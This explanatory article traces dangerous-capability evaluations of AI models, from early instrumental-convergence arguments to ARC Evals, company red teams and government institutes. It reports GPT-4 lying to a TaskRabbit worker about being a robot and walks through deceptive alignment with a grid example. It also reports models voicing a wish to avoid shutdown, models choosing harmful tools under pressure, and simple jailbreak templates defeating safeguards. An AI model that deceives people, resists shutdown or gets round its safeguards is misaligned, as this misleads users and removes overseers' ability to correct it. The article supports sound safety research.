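# Dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models: what they measure and how they changed safety research

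## AI safety research before 2023, and the basic terms

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute substantially to severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a biological weapon, or copying itself to new machines and running there unaided. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests, often before a model's release, and companies use the results to help decide how much protection a model needs. The tests became a major part of AI safety research in 2023. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The field began before 2023, and for most of its history researchers reasoned about systems that nobody could yet build.

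### Basic terms

Most of the models discussed here are language models. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A neural network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train the model on a very large amount of text, adjusting the parameters until its predictions improve. The model then writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Developers use fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples or ratings, to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some requests.

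A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, in a loop. The model writes a command, a program carries it out, the output goes back to the model as new text, and the model writes the next command. The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies the tools, memory and instructions. Older theoretical work uses "agent" more loosely, for anything that picks actions to pursue a goal, as do most of the works below.

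A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare one model with another.

A dangerous-capability evaluation can have the same format as a benchmark, but testers choose its tasks because skill at them would matter to some severe harm. For example, they might give an agent a practice network with known weaknesses and count the machines it takes over. They try to get the model's best performance because they want to measure its capability, which is what it can do when someone tries hard to make it do it. Alignment evaluations test a model's propensity, which is what it tends to do of its own accord. A model that could break into a hospital's network may never do so unless someone asks, and one that often misbehaves may lack the skill to hurt anyone.

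### Resources and shutdown

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteract them, and that several of these tendencies are dangerous to people.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) briefly explains his argument using the example of a robot that plays chess. It defines an intelligent system as one that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so it will act to prevent being shut down. More computers and energy would help it play, so it will try to get them, and its goal gives it no reason to care who owns them. It will also protect its goal from being changed, because a changed system may work against what it used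 to value, as a book-loving system would if an arsonist altered it to burn books.

Omohundro's reason for expecting messy real systems to behave like this maximiser comes from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. The expected utility theorem holds that anyone free of such exploitable flaws must act as if they had a utility function U, which gives each outcome o a number. They must also act as if they always chose the action a with the highest value of Σ P(o|a)·U(o), the average utility of the outcomes weighted by their probability. Omohundro argued that a system able to rewrite itself would look for its own flaws and remove them, and so would move towards this ideal.

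The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which split it into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal can be, so a highly intelligent system could have the sole goal of calculating the decimals of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will pursue them. Bostrom named five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, getting better technology, and acquiring resources.

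Bostrom's claims were more careful than popular retellings suggest. His orthogonality thesis concerns which goals are possible in principle and leaves open which are easy to build. He allowed that an agent with rivals of similar power may not find expansion worthwhile. He also agreed only partly with Omohundro about rationality, because an agent that never expects anyone to exploit its inconsistent beliefs has little reason to spend effort fixing them. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin later objected to the wording of the convergence thesis, arguing that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Sharadin asks whether existing philosophical accounts are adequate, including the one on which promoting a goal means making it more probable.

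The claim was about what any sufficiently capable system would have reason to do. No such system existed in 2012, so the main way to challenge the claim was to find a flaw in its reasoning. A chess program that let its owner shut it down was not evidence against the claim, which did not cover programs that weak. Some critics argued that intelligent systems would become ethical because cooperation and trade would benefit them. Others argued that resources are so plentiful that a powerful system would leave humanity alone.

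Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, tried to replace intuition with proof in this debate. They divide the universe into n regions, each in some state s, and define the agent's utility as a sum over regions: U = U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ). Actions can use up or produce resources, and extra resources can only add to the actions available to the agent, which picks the feasible plan that ends in the highest U. Suppose the agent is indifferent to what happens in one region, where humans might live, so that the region's term in the sum never changes. Suppose also that some plan for that region needs only resources the agent can spare, never leaves it with fewer, and at some point yields new ones. Adding this plan to a strategy that left the region alone does not lower the agent's utility. If the new resources make a better outcome possible in any other region,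 the agent does better by taking them, and in this model it trades with others only as long as trade gains it more than force would.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves say the proof is easy. It is still an answer to the critics who thought indifference would be enough to keep people safe. But the theorem assumes a perfect planner with a fixed utility function, and it gives no reason to think that anyone will build one or that training a neural network would produce one.

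### The abilities a takeover would need

A system with reason to seize resources still has to be able to do it. Bostrom took up that side in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which contains a list of the abilities that would matter most to an AI system trying to take control of the world. A reading-group summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, gives six "superpowers":

- intelligence amplification, for improving itself
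- strategizing, for reaching distant goals against opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- hacking, for stealing hardware and money, and again for escape
- technology research, for weapons, surveillance and space transport
- economic productivity, for earning the money to pay for the rest

An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. In the accompanying scenario, researchers build a system that helps to improve itself. Eventually it becomes the main source of its own progress, and its abilities grow rapidly. It then plans in secret while appearing cooperative, and finally acts openly.

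The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans their dominance, but Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Evidence on that point would have to come from history or from actual systems. The book's list was scenario analysis and came with no tests, although the reading group's suggestions for further research in November 2014 included developing metrics for specific important cognitive abilities.

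### Foundations for idealised agents

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, largely assumed the danger was real and asked how anyone could justify confidence in a system smarter than its designers. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers on topics ranging from decision theory to corrigibility, which means that a system lets its programmers correct it.

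*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains why its research agenda was mathematical. It describes an experiment in which an evolutionary search program had to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Nobody had planned for this, and a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would not have shown it. Soares and Fallenstein argued that a system smarter than people would find stranger shortcuts. They concluded that even extensive testing is not enough, and that designers also need a formal account of why the system should behave well outside the test.

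MIRI wanted an account of intelligence in general like the one Claude Shannon gave for chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950, Shannon described an ideal player that searches the full tree of possible moves. No computer can do this, but practical chess programs approximate it.

One of MIRI's open problems, naturalized induction, was how an AI system should make predictions about a world that contains it. In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff had described an ideal predictor that receives one bit at a time from its environment, considers every computable environment that could have produced the bits so far, and gives more weight to the simpler ones. This predictor is outside the world it predicts. A real AI system runs on a computer inside the world, so the environments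 it should consider are the ones that contain it. It was unclear which environments those are and what "simpler" means among them. Nobody had even stated the problem satisfactorily, let alone solved it.

Progress here meant a definition or a theorem. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that half of the work, showing that a particular working system solves the abstract problem, had to wait until such systems existed. They were betting that the other half, the theory, would still apply to those systems, which was doubtful even then. The best AI systems were neural networks, whose designers do not write down how the network reasons. As late as 2017, sceptics knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of this kind had helped anyone find or fix a fault in a real AI system. By then, MIRI had announced a second agenda to run alongside the first.

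### Deceptive alignment

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* what goals training might give neural networks. Training searches for parameters that score well on some objective. The resulting network may itself search for plans that serve an objective of its own, which may differ from the training objective. For example, if developers reward a program for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red, the program may learn to reach doors or to reach red things. Its behaviour will look the same in either case until it encounters a door of another colour.

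The worrying case is a network that can take into account the difference between its own goal and the one training rewards. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with a small grid. Training rewards reaching corner A, while the network's own goal is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. There are five rounds, and developers can modify the network only after round one and round two. If it goes to B in round one, they change its goal to A, and it has reached B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the last three. A network that takes this into account therefore does best by acting as though it shared its developers' goal until training ends. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment.

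Deceptive alignment has three demanding requirements. The network must have a goal that extends beyond the next change to its parameters. It must be able to model the fact that training is selecting it for some objective, and have some idea of what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end at some point. Hubinger and colleagues treat whether these conditions are possible and whether they are likely as separate questions, and they describe the work as "still only speculative".

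Evidence of deceptive alignment would be unusually hard to get. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, whether a network searches for plans depends on its internal workings. A deceptively aligned network behaves well only as long as it has reason to think that behaving badly would get it modified, so good behaviour in a test is consistent with both an aligned network and a deceptively aligned one. Hubinger and colleagues wanted methods for reading a network's internals and research into when training produces deception.

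### Putting a probability on it

Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assembled many of these pieces into a single argument whose steps a reader could accept or reject one by one. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring power (scientific research, engineering, strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would involve.
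2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with high impact, say over a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
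6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, then multiplied the six estimates to get the probability that all of them hold. His rough estimates came to about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised the total to above 10%. He called the figure highly unstable and also warned about the method, which assigns subjective probabilities to a long chain of loosely defined claims.

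Still, this version of the argument was easier to test against evidence than earlier ones. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims came true. Tests of AI systems could most directly inform the first premise, but he discussed it only briefly and concentrated on the second to fifth. When *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restated his premises as claims, it included one that testers can at least look for, which is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

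### Experiments before 2023

Some researchers took a more experimental approach. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, listed five problems that researchers could study in ordinary machine learning systems, including unwanted side effects and systems that score well by gaming their reward. MIRI saw a fair amount of overlap between that list and its own agendas. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind released a set of tiny game worlds for testing such failures. One contains a button that disables the off-switch, so they could check whether a trained program learned to press it. This turned Omohundro's chess robot example into an experiment, though in a world of only a few dozen squares.

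Learning from human feedback made the most practical difference. In a 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues, people repeatedly watched two short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one. A separate neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward for training the robot. The robot learned to do a backflip, a goal that would be hard to write as a formula. OpenAI applied the method to language models, and in 2022 reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model with over a hundred times as many parameters. Companies also began red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Anthropic published nearly 39,000 such attempts in 2022.

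In most of those attempts, people tried to get a chatbot to give offensive, dishonest or otherwise harmful replies. Few experiments of the period measured whether a model could break into a computer or keep itself running. In December 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published a result closer to the older worries. They put large sets of questions to language models and found that training on human feedback made the models express a greater desire to avoid shutdown. This result concerned propensity and relied on the models' own answers. It did not show whether any of the models could have done anything to prevent a shutdown.

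## How the first evaluation programmes were set up

An Anthropic experiment in December 2022 found that language models would express a wish to avoid shutdown. By that summer, a small team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had started working on whether a model could do anything to prevent its own shutdown. ARC was a nonprofit headed by Paul Christiano, who had led the backflip experiment. Beth Barnes, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, ran the team, which took the name ARC Evals. In early 2023 it tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release.

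### The tests of GPT-4 and Claude

ARC Evals concentrated on one ability, autonomous replication. It defined this as a model's ability to keep itself running on a cloud server (a computer rented over the internet), obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself.

In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview from June 2023, Barnes explained why the team tested whether a model could plausibly replicate itself if nobody resisted. Most technologies do limited damage when they go wrong, because a person has to decide when to use them. A system that seeks power and runs without a person in the loop has no such limit. Barnes deliberately left aside whether people would notice the copies and shut them down, or whether the copies could earn money in competition with other AI systems. Leaving out these obstacles lowers the threshold for concern, so a model that falls below it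 gives more reassurance.

Barnes's team looked for the easiest way an AI could take over, picked out the hardest steps, and gave them to a model as tasks. Bostrom had also drawn up his list of superpowers by asking what a takeover would require.

The researchers ran the model as an agent and had it write out its reasoning before each action. They let safe, legal actions go ahead and simulated the results of the others. For example, an email went to one of the researchers, who answered it according to the experiment's instructions. When the model got stuck, they made small changes to the prompt or the tools to see whether it would then succeed.

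OpenAI gave ARC early access to several versions of GPT-4, and described the work in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Its reason for wanting the test came straight from the older theory: for most objectives, the best plans involve gaining power along the way. ARC ran its program on a cloud server with a small amount of money and an account for calling a language model. It then looked at whether the program could make more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust. The tasks included:

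- carrying out a phishing attack (a trick message meant to steal passwords) on a particular person
- installing a freely downloadable language model on another server
- drawing up a sensible overall plan that took account of the weak points in its own situation
- hiding its traces on the server it was using
- hiring people through services such as TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to do simple tasks

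ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at autonomous replication. On a phishing task, according to Barnes, the model could write a fairly detailed plan for a campaign, but the plan read like an article warning potential victims. The model would also send an email linking to a fake website before it had built the website. In a post of 17 March 2023 about both models, Barnes reported that neither could carry out the dangerous activities as a whole, though they had some success with component tasks such as browsing the web, getting people to do things and making long-term plans.

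ARC's evaluation of GPT-4, the first well-known check of a model before release, was limited evidence about the version the public received. ARC never had that final version, which could take in more text at once and was in some cases better at solving problems. Both differences were relevant to what had held the earlier versions back. ARC also couldn't fine-tune the model to correct its repeated mistakes. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it acknowledged that ARC would need to test the final version and fine-tune it before anyone could judge it reliably.

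### The TaskRabbit episode

In OpenAI's brief account of a run that became famous, GPT-4 asks a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asks whether it is a robot, GPT-4 replies that it has a vision impairment. The account left out most of the human help, which ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* later set out step by step.

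The idea of hiring someone came from the prompt. It told the model that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs, that it wanted an account with 2Captcha (a service that solves them for a fee), and that its task was to hire a person to create one. The prompt also included a TaskRabbit login, a debit card with $250 on it and a false name, Mary Brown. ARC had not yet built a tool for browsing the web, so a researcher typed and clicked as the model directed and described the resulting pages in text.

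The model posted the job for $20, chose a worker and answered the worker's questions. The worker created the account. When the model tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and wrote that it could pass the puzzle to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced this with a note that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model then sent the worker a screenshot, received the answer, entered it and got a second puzzle.

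The worker then asked, apparently half-joking, whether the model was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal this and should make up an excuse. It then sent the line about a vision impairment. The worker solved the second puzzle, and the model left a five-star review and a 10% tip. The puzzle had expired by the time the model returned to the 2Captcha site. The researcher didn't want to trouble the worker further and stopped there, so the model never logged in.

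The model had been given a false name, but nobody told it to lie about being a robot. It came up with the excuse itself, and it had reasoned just beforehand that it should hide what it was. This is fair evidence that a language model of early 2023 could deceive a person in pursuit of a task. It does little to show that GPT-4 could get round such an obstacle by itself, because the model's own idea was to ask a copy that couldn't see the puzzle either. A single run also can't show how often the model would lie.

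ARC deliberately allowed this sort of help to explore abilities just beyond what models could do. Barnes expected a working browsing tool to arrive soon, so having a person stand in for one seemed unlikely to change the conclusions much. By June 2023, ChatGPT could access the web through plug-ins. The team still tightened its rules for its next study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, in which researchers overrode an agent only to get past its refusals, never to help it when it was stuck.

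### Why researchers wanted these tests

Barnes's team planned to test both what models could do and what they tended to do, but it started with what they could do. One reason was that refusals did little to stop a model from attempting a task. The other was the possibility of deceptive alignment, because good behaviour in a test can't show that a model isn't faking. Barnes argued that researchers could rule out such faking if a model reasoned too poorly to work out its situation and what its testers knew.

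ARC Evals hoped that evaluations could support a simple safety argument that anyone could check: this model can't replicate itself, so it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. This is now called an inability argument. Once models pass the test, a different argument is needed. ARC Evals wrote in 2023 that if none was available, it would be important to ask whether building more capable systems was an unacceptable risk.

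Another reason for testing models was that their abilities were hard to predict. Developers train a model to predict text and find out afterwards what else it can do. OpenAI noted that new abilities often emerge in more powerful models, and named long-term planning and gathering resources as particularly concerning ones.

Barnes also thought a company should have to pass an evaluation before it builds a much larger model, because use inside the company or by a few early customers could be almost as risky as a public release. Barnes wanted companies to grow their models in fairly small steps, with an evaluation at each one, rather than jump to 100 times the computing power at once. In May 2023, researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and elsewhere made the general case for such tests in the paper "Model evaluation for extreme risks".

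ARC Evals held that a company shouldn't decide alone whether to build or release a model that brings a significant risk of global catastrophe. It considered certifying companies that met voluntary safety standards. METR's *Updates* dates the team's plan to leave ARC to 19 September 2023 and its new name, METR, to 4 December, when it was becoming a separate nonprofit. Donations fund METR, though the companies it assesses have given it free access to their models. This arrangement continued into September 2026, when METR published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before release.

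### The company programmes

ARC did a small part of the testing of GPT-4. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts, some of whom tested whether the model might help people get weapons or break into computers.

The experts put the same questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. In some cases the model cut several hours off the research without making it less accurate. OpenAI concluded that the main risk was quicker access to public but hard-to-find information, especially for people without scientific training. Many answers were too vague to use or contained errors that would have set an attacker back, and longer answers were more likely to be wrong. In cyber-security, the model could explain weaknesses in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them.

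One expert connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature, modifying molecules and checking suppliers' catalogues. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, GPT-4 used the tools to find alternative compounds that were for sale. Without them, it would have looked less capable. The expert ordered one of the compounds, and it arrived at their home even though the supplier had asked for a university or laboratory address. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the home delivery was a mistake.

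These were explorations by experts, with no control group, and OpenAI said they were not a comprehensive evaluation. In October 2023 it set up a Preparedness team to make the work more systematic. The team covered persuasion, cyber-security, autonomous replication, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its early work included *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published in January 2024. The researchers recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, they randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, and gave everyone the same kinds of tasks. This design measures how much the model adds to what people can already find, which the 2023 experts had judged only informally. OpenAI saw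 it as a possible tripwire that would signal a need for caution and more testing.

Anthropic let ARC test Claude and began its own evaluations with biology. In July 2023 it reported that biosecurity specialists had spent more than 150 hours probing its models, and that the models sometimes produced detailed, accurate information at an expert level. The project grew into a permanent group, the Frontier Red Team.

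Google DeepMind's first round of evaluations was broader. *Gemini* (2023), its report on the Gemini 1.0 models, describes tests in four areas.

To test cyber-security skills, the testers gave the models a command line and capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a system or solving a security puzzle. The Ultra model solved several entry-level challenges, but all the models struggled with challenges that required longer exploration and planning. In a separate test, the testers checked whether the models could spot security weaknesses in source code and recognise the software updates that fix them.

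Researchers studied whether the Pro and Ultra models could persuade or deceive human participants in one-to-one conversations. These tests were a more controlled version of what had happened by accident on TaskRabbit.

DeepMind tested for **self-proliferation**, its term for roughly what ARC called autonomous replication. It built agents from Pro and Ultra and gave them difficult tasks in acquiring resources and improving themselves. The work drew on ARC Evals' follow-up study. The agents did not come close to succeeding on most of the tasks.

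DeepMind tested models for situational awareness because a model that could change the computer system around it might remove the limits its developers had set. The researchers gave the models an incentive to do so, but without hints, the models generally did not notice that they could.

The last result depends a good deal on the "without hints" condition. A model that misses an opportunity may still be able to take it once someone points it out, so the test is much better evidence of whether a model would find its own way out than of what it could do with a user's help.

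All of this describes models that are now long out of date. When DeepMind reported on Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its evaluation categories had become weapons of mass destruction, cyber-security, AI research and deceptive alignment. The model did not reach any of the levels at which DeepMind had said stronger protections would be needed. On the AI research tasks, its average was below the human baseline, but its best attempts on two tasks beat the best solutions written by experts. Its cyber-security skills had improved enough that DeepMind started testing more often and sped up its work on protections.

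### The government institutes

Until then, companies had decided whether to run tests or let outsiders in, and British ministers wanted their own source of evidence. In April 2023, the government announced a taskforce on AI models with £100 million in funding, Computer Weekly reported. When its chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, the responsible department employed one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI. In its first progress report, in September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, or companies would be "marking their own homework". The taskforce recruited ARC Evals as a partner, and Christiano joined its advisory board.

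The taskforce soon became permanent as the AI Safety Institute. The prime minister announced the institute on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee. The government published the institute's remit on 2 November, during an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gave the institute's mission as minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. Michelle Donelan's foreword called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment". It also promised to move the discussion from the speculative and philosophical towards the scientific and empirical, which directly describes the change in AI safety research. DSIT said the work should be done in government partly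 because tests that touch on national security need secret knowledge that companies don't have.

DSIT named four priorities for evaluations:

- abilities that could help people do harm, for example in cybercrime or in chemistry and biology
- effects on society, from manipulation to biased answers
- the strength of a system's safeguards
- loss of control, including deceiving operators, replicating and building more powerful systems

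The institute was not a regulator and had no power to block a release. It would not declare any system safe and took no responsibility for release decisions. It relied on companies agreeing to give it access to their models. At Bletchley, nine companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. In February, Hogarth (2024) announced in *AI Safety Institute* that testing before release had begun.

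The first detailed results came in May 2024 and were for models already in public use. The AI Safety Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations May update* covered five models, anonymised as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow.

The cyber tests consisted of 83 public capture-the-flag challenges for secondary-school students, 12 for university students, and 10 private ones that the institute had commissioned. The best models solved more than half of the school challenges but made little progress on the university ones. Memorised answers probably don't explain the results, because the models did about as well on the private challenges as on the public ones, which might have been in their training data.

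In chemistry and biology, the institute wrote more than 600 private questions and compared the models' answers with those of experts who had doctorates or relevant work experience. The experts could search the web and had up to an hour per question. Most of the models performed about as well as the experts. Another language model marked the answers. It almost never passed an answer that human markers had marked wrong, but it agreed with them less often about which answers were partly right.

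The institute also gave some of the models software tasks to do as agents. Two models finished between 20% and 40% of the tasks that would take a skilled engineer less than an hour, and none of those that would take more than four hours. They often made good plans but failed to test their work or correct early mistakes.

The safeguards performed worst. The institute used simple attacks, such as putting a harmful question inside a prepared template, and got every model it tested to answer almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. The attacks did not noticeably reduce accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects. This affects how to interpret the chemistry and biology scores, because a refusal would have done little to keep that knowledge from a determined user.

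Answering questions is much less than making a weapon, and the institute warned that its work gave no assurance that a model was safe or unsafe. Its scores also quickly became outdated. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later showed that models had gone from matching experts on such questions to outperforming them.

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same week as the Bletchley summit. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards, and its job was to write guidance and test advanced models. The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to make their work compatible. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the American institute access to major new models before and after release.

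According to Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*, the British institute had tested 16 models by November and had run several joint exercises with the American one. That month the two institutes published their first joint evaluation, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It covered biology, cyber-security, software and AI development, and safeguards. Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

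## What counts as a dangerous capability

The first evaluation programmes run by companies and governments tested for overlapping sets of abilities, such as hacking, weapons knowledge and self-replication. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) had listed most of these abilities and explained what makes them dangerous.

A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute substantially to harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or a comparable upheaval such as a war between states. Before dangerous-capability evaluations became common, researchers tested models for racial and gender bias, toxic language and reproducing copyrighted text, but very few tests addressed harm on this scale.

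Shevlane and colleagues left out the harm a model does by being bad at an important job, which ordinary accuracy tests can measure. They also left out harm that depends mostly on the social, political and economic forces around AI, because testing a single model reveals little about those forces.

### The nine capabilities

Four of the nine abilities on their list mainly serve attack:

- **Cyber-offence** means finding weaknesses in computer systems, writing code to exploit them, and acting effectively inside a network without being noticed. It also covers a coding assistant that plants subtle bugs for later use.
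- **Weapons acquisition** means getting hold of existing weapons or helping to build new ones, for example by giving usable instructions for a biological weapon.
- **Persuasion and manipulation** means changing people's beliefs, even towards false ones, and getting them to do things they otherwise wouldn't. Google DeepMind was developing a test in which a model has to lead an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word.
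- **Political strategy** means the planning and social understanding needed to gain and use influence among many competing actors.

Deception, situational awareness and self-proliferation would help a model escape human control. Besides making false statements, a deceptive model has to predict how a lie will affect someone and keep track of what to withhold. These skills would be just as useful to a fraudster. Situational awareness includes a model's ability to recognize that it is a model, identify the company that trained it, and tell whether it is in training, in a test or in use. Self-proliferation is roughly what ARC calls autonomous replication, but it also includes breaking out of the developer's systems.

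Long-horizon planning and AI development are more general capabilities. Long-horizon planning is the ability to carry out many dependent steps and adapt when something goes wrong. AI development is the ability to build or improve AI systems, or to make AI developers much more productive. Neither does harm directly, but both could help someone cause extreme harm, which is hard enough that even well-funded terrorist groups often fail at it. Poor planning was one reason GPT-4 failed to complete its phishing task.

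Shevlane and colleagues deliberately omitted skills such as browsing the internet and understanding text, which are useful for nearly everything. Later lists are less strict. The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, names 14 capabilities, including using tools and handling images and sound. The Code treats them as potential sources of risk, so a model that has one isn't automatically dangerous. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

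The most worrying cases combine several abilities. A model may not need all of them itself, because a user can supply a missing one or the model can pay someone for it. GPT-4 did the latter when it hired a TaskRabbit worker with a researcher's help.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, admitted that it was unclear how much ability should count as dangerous. One example they gave of a sufficiently dangerous ability was enabling a non-expert to design and make a new biological or chemical weapon. They wanted rules to cover general-purpose models that could have such abilities, because many of their proposed precautions apply before anyone knows whether a model has those abilities.

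### Capability and propensity

In the philosophical account that Harding and Sharadin (2024) give in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". This doesn't assume that models have a will, because an output counts as a try if the best explanation of it is that it was directed at the task.

Testers can check whether a correct answer reflects a capability by changing the question. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the sign. If the user had told it to always answer 57, changing the numbers would make no difference, and the correct answer would be no evidence of arithmetic. The same kind of check can expose a model that has memorised the answers to a test.

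Harding and Sharadin propose a procedure for deciding whether a model has a capability. Testers give the model many versions of a task under several sets of conditions, such as different prompts, and discard the outputs where it wasn't trying to do the task. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds on the rest under any one set of conditions. The required reliability depends on the capability, and for some harmful ones a single success may be worrying.

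Propensity is a different kind of quantity. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard formula in psychological testing, in which the chance of success is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the ability of the person or model, b is the difficulty of the task, and a is how sharply the chance rises with ability. It is one half when ability equals difficulty, and more ability always raises it. For a propensity, they use a product of two such curves:

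P = A·σ(a(θ − l))·σ(a(u − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of a tendency, and l and u are the limits of the range that suits the task. The constants a and A are set so that the chance of success is 1 in the middle of the range and about a half at either limit. For example, suppose a model must choose between a guaranteed $10, a 50% chance of $30 (worth $15 on average) and a 1% chance of $500 (worth $5 on average). An overly cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500, so both miss the best option. In experiments on six families of models, capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone.

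Those experiments used mostly harmless tendencies, such as preferring red to blue. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) studied tendencies towards hacking, self-proliferation, and biological and chemical harm. The researchers gave models simulated tools that would do the skilled work, so a lack of skill couldn't hold a model back. In each task, a permitted tool and a harmful one could achieve the same result. The instructions warned against the harmful tool, but the permitted one kept returning errors. The researchers then added pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources.

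Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79% on a measure of how readily a model chooses a harmful tool under pressure. OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when researchers gave the harmful tools innocent names but kept the warnings about their consequences. These models often chose actions that they couldn't have carried out unaided. But the scores don't predict ordinary behaviour well, because the permitted tool in the test always fails, so a model has to break the rules or leave the job undone.

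Some developers report capability (what a model can do) separately from propensity (what it tends to do). The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model built for programming, includes a virology test on which the model scored about 24%, close to the human experts' 22%. A separate chapter on propensities covers whether the model's statements contradict its own knowledge, which the virology test doesn't measure.

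### Hard cases

In practice, one test often measures both capability and alignment. Barnes said in June 2023 that this was true of ARC Evals' early tests. If a model didn't do what the team tried to get it to do, it might have been unwilling or unable. A success is easier to interpret, because it shows that the model can do the task and will do it in those conditions.

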